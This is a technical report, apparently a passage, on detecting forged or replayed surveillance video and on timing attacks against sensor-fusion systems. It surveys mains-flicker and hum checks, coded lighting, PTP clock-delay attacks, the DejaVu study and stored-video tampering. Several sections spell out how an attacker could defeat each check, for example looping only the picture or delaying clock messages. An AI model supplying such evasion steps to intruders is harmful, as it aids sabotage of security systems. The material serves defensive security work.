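*Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system, Secure-Pose, that makes a more detailed comparison. It uses a neural network to estimate people's poses from Wi-Fi signals, then compares them with the poses in each short group of video frames, so it can respond within seconds and indicate which person was added or erased. It recognized 99.2 percent of forged streams but wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of genuine ones.

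Another system, WiSil, compares the outlines of people and objects. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) reports that WiSil detected tampered frames with 95 percent accuracy. Radio may also help after someone has blocked or damaged a camera. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes early attempts to reconstruct the missing video from radio signals.

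### Dating a recording by the power grid

Mains electricity alternates about 50 times a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The exact frequency drifts by a few hundredths of a hertz as supply and demand change, and the drift is almost identical everywhere on a connected grid. If a recording has picked up the drift, an analyst can work out when the recording was made by matching the drift to a log of the grid's frequency.

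Video can pick it up from lamps. A mains lamp brightens during both halves of each electrical cycle, so it flickers at twice the grid frequency, 100 or 120 Hz. That is too fast for an ordinary camera to follow frame by frame, but the flicker can still appear at a lower, false frequency, in the same way that a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2017), in *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos*, give the formula:

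apparent frequency = |f − k × s|

Here f is the flicker frequency, s is the frame rate and k is the whole number that brings the result below half the frame rate.

| Frames per second | 100 Hz flicker appears at | 120 Hz flicker appears at |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 Hz | 0 Hz |
| 29.97 | 10.09 Hz | 0.12 Hz |
| 27 | 8 Hz | 12 Hz |
| 25 | 0 Hz | 5 Hz |
| 10 | 0 Hz | 0 Hz |

At exactly 25 frames a second, every frame catches a 100 Hz lamp at the same point in its flicker, so the video doesn't show the flicker. If the grid drifts to 50.01 Hz, the lamp flickers at 100.02 Hz, which appears at 10.02 Hz in 30-frame video. In 25-frame video it appears at 0.02 Hz, or one cycle every 50 seconds, which is easy to confuse with the effect of a passing cloud. This check needs the full-rate video because the 10 frames a second that the substation's model analyzes would lose the signal on both 50 Hz and 60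 Hz grids.

Most modern sensors expose a picture row by row from top to bottom, which lets them record a lamp's flicker even at 25 frames a second. If reading a frame takes 20 milliseconds, a lamp flickering at 100 Hz goes through two cycles and leaves faint light and dark bands in the picture. A sensor with 1,000 rows would sample the light 50,000 times a second while reading each frame.

However, the frame rate can also produce a false signal. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *Frame Rate, Not the Grid*, point out that automatic exposure and video compression change the brightness of whole frames. Those changes create signals at multiples of the frame rate. At 25 frames per second, one of those multiples is 100 Hz, the frequency at which lights flicker on a 50 Hz grid. In 346 clips at common frame rates, the grid frequency measured from every clip was the one its frame rate predicted. An unusual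 rate such as 27 avoids the problem, and on a 50 Hz grid so does 30, because none of its multiples is near 100.

The scene matters too. In *Electric Network Frequency Optical Sensing Devices*, Moysiadis, Karantaidis and Kotropoulos (2023) set up a 30-frame-per-second camera to resemble a surveillance camera and compared the flicker it recorded with the mains signal. They measured the match by correlation, which is 1 when two signals rise and fall together perfectly.

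| Scene | Best correlation with the mains |
|---|---|
| Well-lit room with a moving jacket | 0.997 |
| Cluttered room with a person, medium light | 0.87 |
| Dim hallway with a person | 0.81 |
| The same cluttered room, dimmer light | 0.73 |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the analysis settings that worked best for each scene. They used halogen and incandescent bulbs and left LED lamps for future work. Some LED power supplies smooth out nearly all the flicker.

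The substation would be a poor site for this method. Sunlight does not flicker, and the cameras' built-in infrared lamps receive direct current through the network cable, so they probably do not flicker with the grid either. The owner would have to put a mains-powered lamp in each camera's view, and the check would work only after dark.

### A loop that stays up to date

A moved chair or a change in the light may expose an attacker who replays last week's footage. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (Nagothu, Schwell and colleagues, 2019) showed how a compromised camera could avoid this. The attack program ran on a small computer with a webcam. Whenever nothing was moving, it replaced its stored clip with a new recording of the scene, so the clip included recent changes in lighting and furniture.

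The program started the attack when it recognized the intruder's face, though a code printed on a T-shirt could also trigger it. It waited until the scene was still again before switching to the stored clip, so nobody disappeared abruptly from the picture. It did not need to contact an outside server, so network monitoring might not reveal it. The researchers tested it mainly indoors and expected it to work less well on a busy street, where the scene is rarely still.

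Even a clip that is only minutes old contains the wrong stretch of grid drift. Nagothu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge*, looked for it in the camera's sound, because microphones pick up the hum of mains equipment by day and night. Their detector estimates the hum's frequency at successive moments and measures the frequency of the mains supply at the same time. It then calculates the correlation

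ρ = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²]

where aᵢ is the frequency in the sound, pᵢ is the frequency at the power socket, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A correlation below 0.8 counts as a possible attack.

With 10 seconds of sound, the detector gave many false alarms, probably because the frequency changes too little in that time to stand out from measurement errors. With 30 or 60 seconds, it clearly distinguished genuine sound from replayed sound, and the method also worked on an inexpensive Foscam surveillance camera. The paper does not give an overall false alarm rate. Thirty seconds also exceeds the substation's 10-second limit, so the check could serve only as a backup.

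A more serious weakness is that the hum authenticates the sound but not the picture. The 2019 attack replaced both so that they would match. An intruder who knows about the detector could loop the picture and leave the live sound alone, and the correlation would stay high. The intruder would have to move quietly, but at a substation the transformers' hum might cover some of the noise.

### Synthetic video flickers too

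Wyton and Rehman (October 2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, found that mains flicker was about as strong in AI-generated video as in real footage. They had assumed that generated video would lack this flicker because a video generator has no connection to a power grid.

In a companion study of frame rates, 804 of 1,072 real and generated clips had a measurable signal near 100 or 120 Hz. The signal's strength separated real from generated clips no better than guessing (AUC 0.509). The apparent grid frequency followed the frame rate here too. All 100 clips from a generator that produces 25 frames a second seemed to come from a 50 Hz grid, while nearly all the clips from generators that produce 24 or 30 seemed to come from a 60 Hz grid.

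The presence of flicker is therefore no evidence that video is real. Nor can it reveal a replay, because old footage contains genuine flicker. Comparing the flicker with a log of the grid's drift can expose both faked flicker and replays. Wyton and Rehman made this comparison with the hum in sound recordings. Among the 38 percent of recordings with a clear enough hum to use, it separated true recording times from false ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.0), and it could place a recording of unknown date to within about a second in a 24-hour log. Over all 40 recordings in the test, the AUC fell to 0.774.

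Britain and continental Europe have public logs of grid frequency, but access to American records is restricted and China publishes none. These gaps matter to an investigator whose clip comes from outside Britain and continental Europe, but the owner of a monitored site can record the frequency from a wall socket. Moysiadis and colleagues found that a simple light sensor aimed at a mains-powered lamp works almost as well, with correlations above 0.99.

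### Putting a code in the scene

Anyone with a power socket, including an attacker, can measure the drift in the grid's frequency. The owner can instead put a signal in the scene that outsiders cannot predict. In *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, Valente and Cárdenas placed a display in the camera's view that showed random text or a QR code. A separate computer chooses what to display and checks that it appears in the video. The camera needs no new software, so this works with older cameras.

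An attacker could fake a lamp that only turns on and off by saving one picture with the lamp on and another with it off, then showing whichever was needed. The code must be long enough that it never repeats in practice. It must also change every few seconds, or the attacker could freeze the first picture that contains a new code and show it until the code changes.

A program will sometimes misread text in a genuine picture. Valente and Cárdenas therefore add up errors over time:

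Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + εₖ − δ)

S is the running score, ε is the error in the latest reading, and δ is an allowance slightly larger than the usual error. If the program normally misreads 10 percent of the characters and δ is 0.12, the score stays near zero on live video. Old footage shows the wrong code, so perhaps 90 percent of the characters are wrong, and each reading adds 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 to the score. If the alarm threshold is 2, the third wrong code triggers the alarm. With a new code every two seconds and a two-second delay in sending the warning, the operator would be alerted about eight seconds after the old footage starts.

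Because the code occupies only part of the picture, an attacker who controls the camera can cut the display out of the live video and paste it over old footage.

Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, put the code in the light itself, so that it reaches most of the scene. A small controller varies a lamp's brightness in a secret, random-looking pattern that is too faint for most people to notice. To recover it, the analyst compares each pixel's brightness y(t) with the known code c(t):

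r = Σ c(t) y(t) / Σ c(t)²

The result r shows how strongly that point reflects the coded lamp. Calculating r for every pixel gives a picture of the scene as that lamp alone would light it. A pasted-in object usually appears black because the coded light never fell on it. Replayed footage contains the code from the wrong time.

The calculation works because the code adds up over many frames while random noise largely cancels. If the code is a quarter as strong as the noise in one frame, it is about five times as strong as the noise over 450 frames (0.25 × √450 ≈ 5.3). That takes 15 seconds at 30 frames a second, although averaging over many pixels could shorten it.

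The researchers demonstrated the method in nine real scenes, including a public event where an audience of more than 100 did not notice the flicker. They used computer screens and a modified lamp that cost less than $50. They designed the method to expose edited videos of speeches and interviews, and did not test it as a live alarm. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (2025) describes VeriLight, another system for speeches, which uses modulated light to add signatures to every recording the audience makes.

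Sunlight is the main obstacle outdoors. The usual method of matching the code failed in the one outdoor scene dominated by sunlight, and Michael and colleagues had to find shaded areas where the code was still detectable. Constant movement and very heavy compression also weaken the evidence. Coded infrared lamps might work well at the substation at night, when they provide most of the light, but nobody appears to have tested this.

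### How an attacker could copy each signal

| Check | Time needed in the tests | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi movement (SurFi) | Five movements, at least 50 seconds | Imitate the movements in the old footage, or replay old Wi-Fi data too |
| Mains hum in sound | 30 to 60 seconds | Keep the live sound and replace only the picture |
| Mains flicker in video | Up to about two minutes | Remove the old flicker and add the current one |
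| Random code on a display | A few seconds | Paste the live display over old footage |
| Coded lamps | About 15 seconds | Steal the code, or copy the live changes in brightness |

Lakshmanan and colleagues assumed that nobody can loop Wi-Fi measurements, since there were no known cases. But if the measurements and the video cross the same unprotected network, an attacker there could replace both. The Wi-Fi receiver therefore needs its own authenticated connection.

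Imitating recorded movements in front of a SurFi system would be difficult, since the timing has to match over several events. If the old footage shows an empty room, it is easier for the attacker to choose a moment when someone else is moving near the receiver, so that the operator dismisses the mismatch.

Mains flicker is probably easier to forge than the research on it suggests. An attacker can measure the grid's frequency in real time from any socket on the same grid. To train their detector, Wyton and Rehman suppressed the flicker in existing clips and inserted an artificial one, which is most of what a forger would have to do. Their study excludes attackers who insert a genuine signal from the right grid and time.

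Coded lamps are harder to copy because the code is secret, but somebody has to store that code and share it with the computer that checks the video. Lakshmanan and colleagues cite this need to store and share the code as a reason to prefer Wi-Fi. Michael and colleagues tested several attacks in which the attacker knows that the lamps carry a code, and found that errors in copying the code usually left visible traces.

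An empty, still scene may be easier to fake than the scenes Michael and colleagues studied. An intruder who controls the camera can see how the brightness of any patch of wall or ground changes live, and could apply those changes to old footage of the same view. Michael and colleagues say their method has particular trouble with edits that only rescale the brightness of existing surfaces.

### How many false alarms to expect

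SurFi's false alarm rate of 0.1 percent sounds low, but it applies to each decision. If a system makes 100 decisions per camera per day, 12 cameras produce

12 × 100 × 0.001 = 1.2 false alarms a day

and 1,000 cameras produce 100. If an operator spends five minutes on each, those 100 take more than eight hours, or one person's whole shift.

| False alarm rate per decision | 12 cameras | 1,000 cameras |
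|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (Secure-Pose) | 21.6 a day | 1,800 a day |
| 0.1% (SurFi) | 1.2 a day | 100 a day |
| 0.033% (the substation's limit) | 0.4 a day | 33 a day |

The substation's limit is one false alarm per camera a month, and SurFi's false-alarm rate would produce three. Real replays are also rare. If the site has one every ten years, the operator will receive about 4,400 false alarms for each real replay.

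Deciding more often produces more false alarms. A hundred decisions a day is one about every 14 minutes, so an intruder could come and go between decisions. At one decision every 10 seconds, as the substation's limit requires, the 12 cameras would give about 104 false alarms a day.

The system could wait for two positive decisions in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, both decisions would be wrong once in a million pairs, and each camera would give a false alarm about once in 27 years. But errors tend to cluster, since a second person moving behind a wall may disturb several decisions. If 20 percent of false results are followed by another, each camera gives about 0.6 false alarms a month. That still meets the limit, but the warning comes one decision later.

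SurFi makes a decision only after the Wi-Fi signal shows movement, so 100 decisions a day is realistic for a shop but not for an unstaffed substation. A quiet site would have far fewer false alarms, but SurFi would also have less movement to check. An intruder's crossing might be the only movement that night, and SurFi detected 36 percent of the loops when it had a single movement to check.

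## Protecting the clocks that combine several sensors

Comparing video with a second record works only if both records carry the right time. SurFi, the Wi-Fi check, tolerates a difference of only about two seconds, so if a camera's clock is three seconds off, live video looks much like looped footage. Systems that combine sensors moment by moment need their clocks to agree much more closely.

### Pairing data by timestamp

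Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one interpretation. Self-driving vehicles often combine camera images, which show what an object is, with laser (lidar) scans, which measure how far away it is. Each sensor sends data at its own rate and network delays vary, so the fusion software matches images to scans by timestamp rather than by order of arrival.

The *capture time* u is when the sensor recorded the data, and the *reported time* t is the timestamp attached to it. The *pairing tolerance* τ is the largest difference in reported times that the software accepts. It pairs an image c with a scan l if

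|t_c − t_l| ≤ τ

The software has no access to the capture times. If the two timestamps are wrong by e_c and e_l, the real gap can be as large as

|u_c − u_l| ≤ τ + |e_c| + |e_l|

Suppose a car is moving at 20 meters a second and the scanner makes 10 scans a second, so the car moves two meters between scans. If an attacker puts the current time on the previous scan, the software pairs it with the current image. Both the scan and the image are genuine, but the laser points show the car two meters behind its true position. For a car 4.5 meters long, the old and new outlines share 2.5 meters of a combined length of 6.5 meters, or 38 percent. Many tests count a detection as correct only if the overlap exceeds 50 percent, so they would count this one as a miss.

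The tolerance is harder to choose when sensors run at different rates. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that averages two camera images, one taken 50 milliseconds before a laser scan and the other 50 milliseconds after. Earlier definitions count those 50 milliseconds as misalignment even when everything works perfectly. The paper's definition lets the designer specify the intended spacing and counts only departures from it. A tolerance set this way can be much tighter, so an attacker can shift the timing less before exceeding it.

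### How delay misleads a clock

Devices usually get the time by exchanging messages with a master clock. In the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which many vehicles and industrial networks use, the master sends a message at time A and the device receives it at B by its own clock. The device sends a message back at C, and the master receives it at D. The device then calculates how far ahead of the master it is:

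offset = [(B − A) − (D − C)] / 2

The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If each takes 1 millisecond and the clocks already agree, the offset is zero. If an attacker delays the device's message by 200 milliseconds, the result is (1 − 201) / 2 = −100. The device calculates that its clock is 100 milliseconds slow and moves it forward by that amount, which puts it a full laser scan out of step.

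*Encryption is Futile* (2018) takes its title from this attack, which works without reading or changing any message. *SoK: State of the Time* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) describes other ways to falsify time, including sending false satellite signals, taking control of a device's operating system, and aiming a laser at the quartz crystal that drives its clock. A clock under attack may jump, run fast or slow, or become less precise.

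### The DejaVu study

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called DejaVu in *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving*, a paper for the 2026 SaTML conference on secure machine learning. They identified three assumptions behind fusion software and broke each in turn: that the sensors' clocks agree, that nobody has changed the timestamps, and that the data comes from the real sensors.

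The researchers attacked the clocks on a laboratory copy of a car's Ethernet network. One small computer replayed recorded camera images, another replayed laser scans, and a third paired the images with the scans, allowing a time difference of up to 0.1 seconds. A fourth sent no sensor data but advertised itself as a better clock, so under PTP's rules the others adopted it as their master. It then repeatedly set the time back by a fraction of a second.

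The sensor software doesn't send data stamped earlier than its last message, so both sensors stopped sending until their clocks caught up. They resumed at different moments, and the third computer began pairing data from different times. At a site like the substation, so many short gaps would probably trigger the rule that adds up missing video.

In a second test, the attacker moved the scanner's timestamps five seconds ahead while sending live scans, and the software again made false pairs. The attacker used the third method, impersonating a scanner, later in a driving simulation.

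The researchers delayed data from two public driving datasets to measure the effect on detection. KITTI was recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), the measure of detection quality used earlier for radio interference.

| Detector and data | Object | Normal mAP | mAP with laser data one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
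| MVXNet, KITTI | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet, KITTI | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

The largest fall was 88.5 percent, in MVXNet's score for cars. Delaying the camera hardly affected MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by only 7.4 percent. When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's score for cars fell to 9.6.

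Tracking showed the opposite pattern. The researchers tested MMF-JDT, which follows cars from frame to frame, on KITTI. They measured multiple object tracking accuracy:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / real objects

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) falls when a tracker makes errors such as identity switches, in which it mistakes one car for another. A three-frame camera delay reduced MOTA by 73 percent. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced it by only 1.4 percent, but random delays of up to five frames, different for each sensor, reduced it by 60.5 percent.

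The simulation used Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a map of a Tokyo district. The attacker impersonated the car's three laser scanners and sent old scans with new timestamps. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Autoware relied mainly on the scanners to detect objects in this setup, so the crash is better evidence that old laser data is dangerous than that mismatched pairs are.

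Shahriar and colleagues did not test a physical vehicle or include the varying delays of a real network. Their attack also requires access to the vehicle's network and detailed knowledge of its sensors.

### Why detection and tracking depend on different sensors

A 3D detector has to put a box in the right place, and the laser scanner measures position directly. Old laser data therefore puts the box in the wrong place, while a slightly old image may still show that the object is a car. A tracker has to recognize the same car in successive frames, and Shahriar and colleagues suggest that color and texture help more with that than a sparse set of laser points.

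The split also depends on how a model combines its data. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues tested four detectors on four KITTI driving scenes. The table gives the share of objects each detector found in one scene, a long left turn past parked cars.

| Detector | What it combines | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Scanner 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
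| CLOCs | Finished detections from each sensor | 98% | 5% | 1% |
| Frustum ConvNet | Laser points in areas the camera selects | 85% | 8% | 3% |
| EPNet | Partly processed data | 96% | 91% | 2% |
| VirConv-L | Raw data | 94% | 94% | 91% |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that combining raw data early makes a model more robust, because it can use one sensor to make up for the other. But they tested only one detector of each type, which is weak evidence. Shahriar and colleagues report that MVXNet also combines its data early, yet a scanner delay of one frame cut its score for cars by 88.5 percent. A buyer would do better to test the particular model with delayed data than to choose it by type.

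### How far this applies to fixed sites

A moving vehicle makes misalignment worse, because even a parked car appears in a different place in each scan. Software can correct for the vehicle's own movement. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) applied that correction to a detector called CMT and delayed its laser data by half a second. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell only from 61.0 to 58.6 for stationary objects, but from 36.8 to 11.9 for moving ones.

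A fixed site doesn't need the correction, so its fences and buildings stay aligned, but an intruder moves. If the example substation added a laser scanner, somebody running at 4 meters a second would shift 0.4 meters in a tenth of a second and two meters in half a second. A rule that requires both sensors to place the person within one meter would still work with the shorter delay but fail with the longer one. A rule that raises an alert when either sensor finds somebody does not need matching times.

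The DejaVu percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at the substation, which has ten seconds to respond and doesn't need exact 3D boxes. They are more relevant to roadside monitoring, where cars move at 20 meters a second. Wang and colleagues note that roadside units keep independent clocks, which are hard to synchronize.

### A wrong clock at a single-camera site

A site with one camera still compares its video with door logs, alert schedules and the receiver's clock.

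Suppose somebody climbs the substation's fence at 02:14:00 and opens the control building's door at 02:14:40. If the camera's clock is a minute fast, the records show the door opening 20 seconds before the person climbs the fence, which looks like somebody leaving. Two events can appear in the wrong order whenever the clock error is larger than the time between them.

Clock errors also make freshness checks fail. If a camera's clock is three seconds behind, its signed video breaks the two-second rule, and the receiver rejects every group even though the video is live. If all 12 cameras fail the check at once, their shared time source is a likely cause. The receiver's own clock matters more, because an attacker who sets it back exactly 24 hours can make last night's recording pass the time check, although the counter in the signed video would still reveal the replay.

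Alerts can carry the wrong time even without an attack. Suppose a camera misses a daylight saving change and runs an hour slow. An alert rule for 22:00 to 06:00 that uses the camera's clock then starts at 23:00 real time, so anyone who enters between 22:00 and 23:00 triggers no alert. If the control room sorts alerts by camera time, a new alert may also appear below alerts from other sites that are up to an hour older. The AI server should apply the schedule using its own checked clock, sort alerts by arrival time, and store both the arrival time and the camera time with each alert.

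*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points to a related weakness in programs that monitor industrial networks for intruders. These programs often group data into time windows. If the data is out of sync, some of it can fall into the wrong window and change what the program detects.

### Getting trustworthy time

Authentication stops an outsider from posing as the master clock or changing its messages. The delay it adds is small for a camera. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which authentication in software added at least 70 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the 0.1-second tolerance. The same work demonstrates attacks on PTP that made a cellular base station fail, which is why telecom operators need authentication.

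Authentication does not stop delay attacks. *PTPsec* (2024) detects them by comparing travel times over redundant network paths, and it detected and countered every attack in the paper's own tests. The substation's cameras have only one cable each, so they have no second path to compare. Authentication also cannot help once an intruder controls the device's operating system, a case that *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) examines.

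Several time sources help if they fail independently, so two network sources that share a cable count as one. With three independent sources, the receiver can use the middle value, and one false source cannot move the clock far. A disagreement between only two sources reveals a problem but not which source is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues recommend combining PTP, satellite time and a local hardware clock.

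Limiting how fast a clock can shift gives the operator time to respond. *A Security Analysis and Revised Security Extension for the Precision Time Protocol* (2016) describes a program that by default lets a clock shift by at most 0.5 milliseconds a second. At that rate, an attacker needs 200 seconds to create an error of 100 milliseconds and 83 days to create one of an hour. The limit protects an alert schedule well but protects sensor fusion for only a few minutes. It may not apply when a device starts up and sets its clock from scratch, so after a power cut the receiver should treat a feed as unverified until it has checked the camera's time.

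### Checking arrival times and motion

The receiver can record when data arrives and subtract the reported time. On a quiet network the difference should stay within a few milliseconds of its usual value.

| What the attacker does | Arrival time minus reported time |
|---|---|
| Delays scans on the network | Rises by the delay |
| Puts timestamps five seconds ahead on live scans | Falls by five seconds |
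| Shifts only the scanner's clock | Changes by the clock error |
| Shifts every clock on the site together | Stays the same |
| Sends old scans with new timestamps | Stays the same |

This check takes little computation, and it forces an attacker who wants to delay data to also falsify the timestamps. Authenticating sensor messages prevents the last attack unless the attacker has the key. Otherwise, the system has to check the data itself.

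If a person walks left in the video, the laser points should move left at the same moment. *Diagnosing Temporal Misalignment in Multichannel Time-Series Classification with Minimum Description Length* (2026) notes that raw signals are difficult to compare because a picture and a set of distances have little in common. Shahriar and colleagues therefore trained a network to convert both into a shared format in which data from the same moment looks similar. Their detector compares the last three images with the last three scans and flags patterns unlike those in normal data. Against constant delays, its AUC was 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes. Random delays were harder to detect, with AUCs of 0.918 and 0.881, because they sometimes leave the data briefly aligned.

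An early version of the DejaVu study proposed a different detector, AION, which looks for the sequence of image and scan pairings that gives the best overall match. If the latest image best matches an older scan, the timing is probably wrong. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested AION against seven kinds of delay. With one sensor under attack, AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, and each check took about 3.3 milliseconds.

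But when the attacker froze both sensors together, AUC fell to 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, far worse than guessing. Frozen data matches itself better than live data does, so the attack looked more normal than ordinary driving. An intruder at the substation who replayed old video with the matching laser scans would have the same advantage. The check also has little change to compare on a quiet night, because an empty strip looks the same in every frame.

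False alarms are another obstacle at ten comparisons a second. As with the shielded pixels, a fixed site would need several bad results close together before warning the operator.

### Training on delayed data

A model can learn to tolerate late sensor data. At the self-driving company Zoox, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added about one delayed example to the training data for every 80 normal ones, as described in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*. With the camera 100 milliseconds late, the original model's recall for pedestrians fell from 37.6 to 5.7 percent. The retrained model recalled 34.4 percent, and it did almost as well as the original when nothing was late. Ignoring the camera altogether gave a recall of 37.5 percent, so Fan and colleagues suggest dropping a sensor once its delay exceeds about 150 milliseconds.

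Such training can make a model worse in normal conditions. When Wang and colleagues retrained one detector on delayed data, its mAP with synchronized sensors fell from 62.0 to 53.6. Their method avoids most of this loss by estimating how fast objects are moving and shifting the old data to match. With laser data half a second late, it raised CMT's mAP for moving objects from 11.9 to 32.3. Longer delays are harder to correct because objects may have appeared or left in the meantime. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026), which covers combining data from separate units, reports that its corrections worked well for delays of up to three frames but much less well at seven.

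Fan's and Wang's methods both use the reported times to work out how old the data is. If an attacker puts a current timestamp on an old scan, the calculated delay is zero and Wang's method makes no correction. Retraining therefore helps with ordinary network delays but does not replace trustworthy clocks. Shahriar and colleagues propose that a vehicle slow down or leave more space when its system detects a delay it cannot correct. A fixed site can mark the feed as unverified and raise alerts from each sensor separately until the sensors' times agree again.

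## Protecting stored video and event records

A frame that passes every live check at the substation is saved to the recorder's disk, where it might stay for a month. An intruder who failed to prevent an alert can still delete the recording, alter it, or edit the log so the alert seems never to have happened.

### What an AI monitor does with old video

An operator who receives an alert usually opens the recording to see what caused it. If the clip is missing or shows an empty strip, the operator may dismiss a correct alert.

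Models also search old footage. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes how AI catalogs video from cameras made by Flock Safety, an American company best known for license plate readers. Users type a description, and the system finds footage that seems to match. An investigator at the substation might search for everyone who approached the transformers in the past month, but the system can only find footage that is still on the disk.

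Some clips become training data. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that Flock used workers in the Philippines to review and classify footage for its machine-learning models. A false clip or label in storage can therefore affect how a later model behaves.

| Damage | What later analysis gets | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No match for the missing period | A gap in the recording |
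| Encryption for ransom | Files it cannot open | Read errors |
| Early overwriting | A shorter history | The oldest video is too recent |
| Altered clip | A false scene | A failed signature or hash |
| Altered event log | Genuine video with a false label or time | A break in a linked log |
| Filled disk | Nothing after the disk filled up | Write errors |

A search program that skips missing or unreadable files will report "nobody found", the same result it would give if nobody had appeared. The program should list every gap. A figure for total coverage doesn't help much, because a ten-minute deletion removes only 0.02 percent of a 30-day history.

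An event log is easier to edit than video. If an intruder changes "person" to "fox" in one log entry, the clip still shows the person, but an investigator who starts from the log may never open it.

Encrypting the recordings keeps outsiders from watching them but doesn't necessarily prevent changes. Aribilola, Asghar and Lee (2022), in *DEMIS*, encrypted parts of surveillance videos with ChaCha20, a cipher that combines the picture data p with a secret sequence k. They then simulated attacks that changed or inserted encrypted data. With this type of cipher, the stored data is

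c = p ⊕ k

where ⊕ flips each bit of p wherever the matching bit of k is 1. If an attacker flips further bits, d, in the stored data, decryption gives p ⊕ d. The attacker has changed the picture without knowing the key. Someone who already knows what the empty strip looks like could even choose the new content. This is harder with compressed video, where most random changes produce visible damage. Authenticated encryption prevents it by adding a code that no longer matches if anybody changes the file.

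### Ransomware on Washington's police recorders

In January 2017, days before a presidential inauguration, ransomware infected 123 of the 187 recorders for police cameras in public places in Washington, D.C. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the cameras could not record from January 12 to January 15. City staff took the recorders offline, removed the software and restarted them.

According to CyberScoop, the city discovered the infection after police reported faulty cameras at four sites. A routine check would probably have found it too, because 123 of the 187 recorders were infected, and a random sample of three would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

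Neither report suggests that the attackers wanted to hide an event. In December 2017, US prosecutors charged two Romanians and described the intrusion as part of a scheme to spread ransomware by email. The case shows that outsiders can stop cameras from recording across much of a city. A burglar can get rid of video evidence without computer skills by carrying off the recorder.

### The stolen Flock camera

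On September 16, 2026, the news sites 404 Media and WIRED published a joint investigation of a Flock camera that hackers had pulled down from above a road. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software, Revealing How the Company Tracks Cars* (Cox, 2026) reports that they copied nearly all of the camera's data and were publishing their method so that others could repeat it. An outside expert stressed in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026) that the hackers did not break into Flock's cloud network.

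TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that some sections of a stolen Flock camera's storage were unencrypted, and one contained a key that unlocked another section full of recordings. The hackers recovered 27,321 silent clips of one to two seconds each, or roughly 8 to 15 hours of video. Much of the most sensitive storage remained encrypted.

According to its logs, the camera took 1.6 million images of about 50,200 vehicles over about 21 days. Some headlines give this as the number of images the camera yielded, but we can't tell from this count how many were still on the device.

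Flock Safety states in *Data Privacy and Access* (2019) that it encrypts all footage, on the device and in the cloud, and removes images from the camera after uploading them. Flock may well have encrypted the clips, but leaving the key in an unlocked section of the same camera removed much of the protection. The camera may never have uploaded the clips, in which case the rule of deleting images after upload would not have removed them.

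TechSpot reports that Flock responded by warning that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. The company also said nobody had reported the problem through its vulnerability disclosure process and that it did not have enough detail to assess the claims.

Flock had faced similar questions in 2025, when the security researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Flock reader, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026). In reply to a white paper on its devices that November, Flock Safety (2025) said that an attacker would need physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". That is a weak defense for a camera on a roadside pole, and once one group publishes its method, later thieves need much less knowledge.

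According to TechSpot, the camera also ran out of storage space, and its logs list over 27,000 errors from trying to save full-resolution pictures. Nobody has attributed these errors to an attack. If each error meant one lost image, the camera lost about one in every 60 it took.

### How a higher bitrate shortens the history

Most recorders delete the oldest video when the disk fills up. The number of days they keep is

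days = capacity / (cameras × bitrate × 86,400 / 8)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The substation's 12 cameras at 4 megabits a second produce about 518 gigabytes a day, so a 16-terabyte disk holds 30.9 days.

| Bitrate | Data per day | History kept |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras at 4 Mbit/s | 518 GB | 30.9 days |
| One camera at 8, the rest at 4 | 562 GB | 28.5 days |
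| All cameras at 8 Mbit/s | 1,037 GB | 15.4 days |

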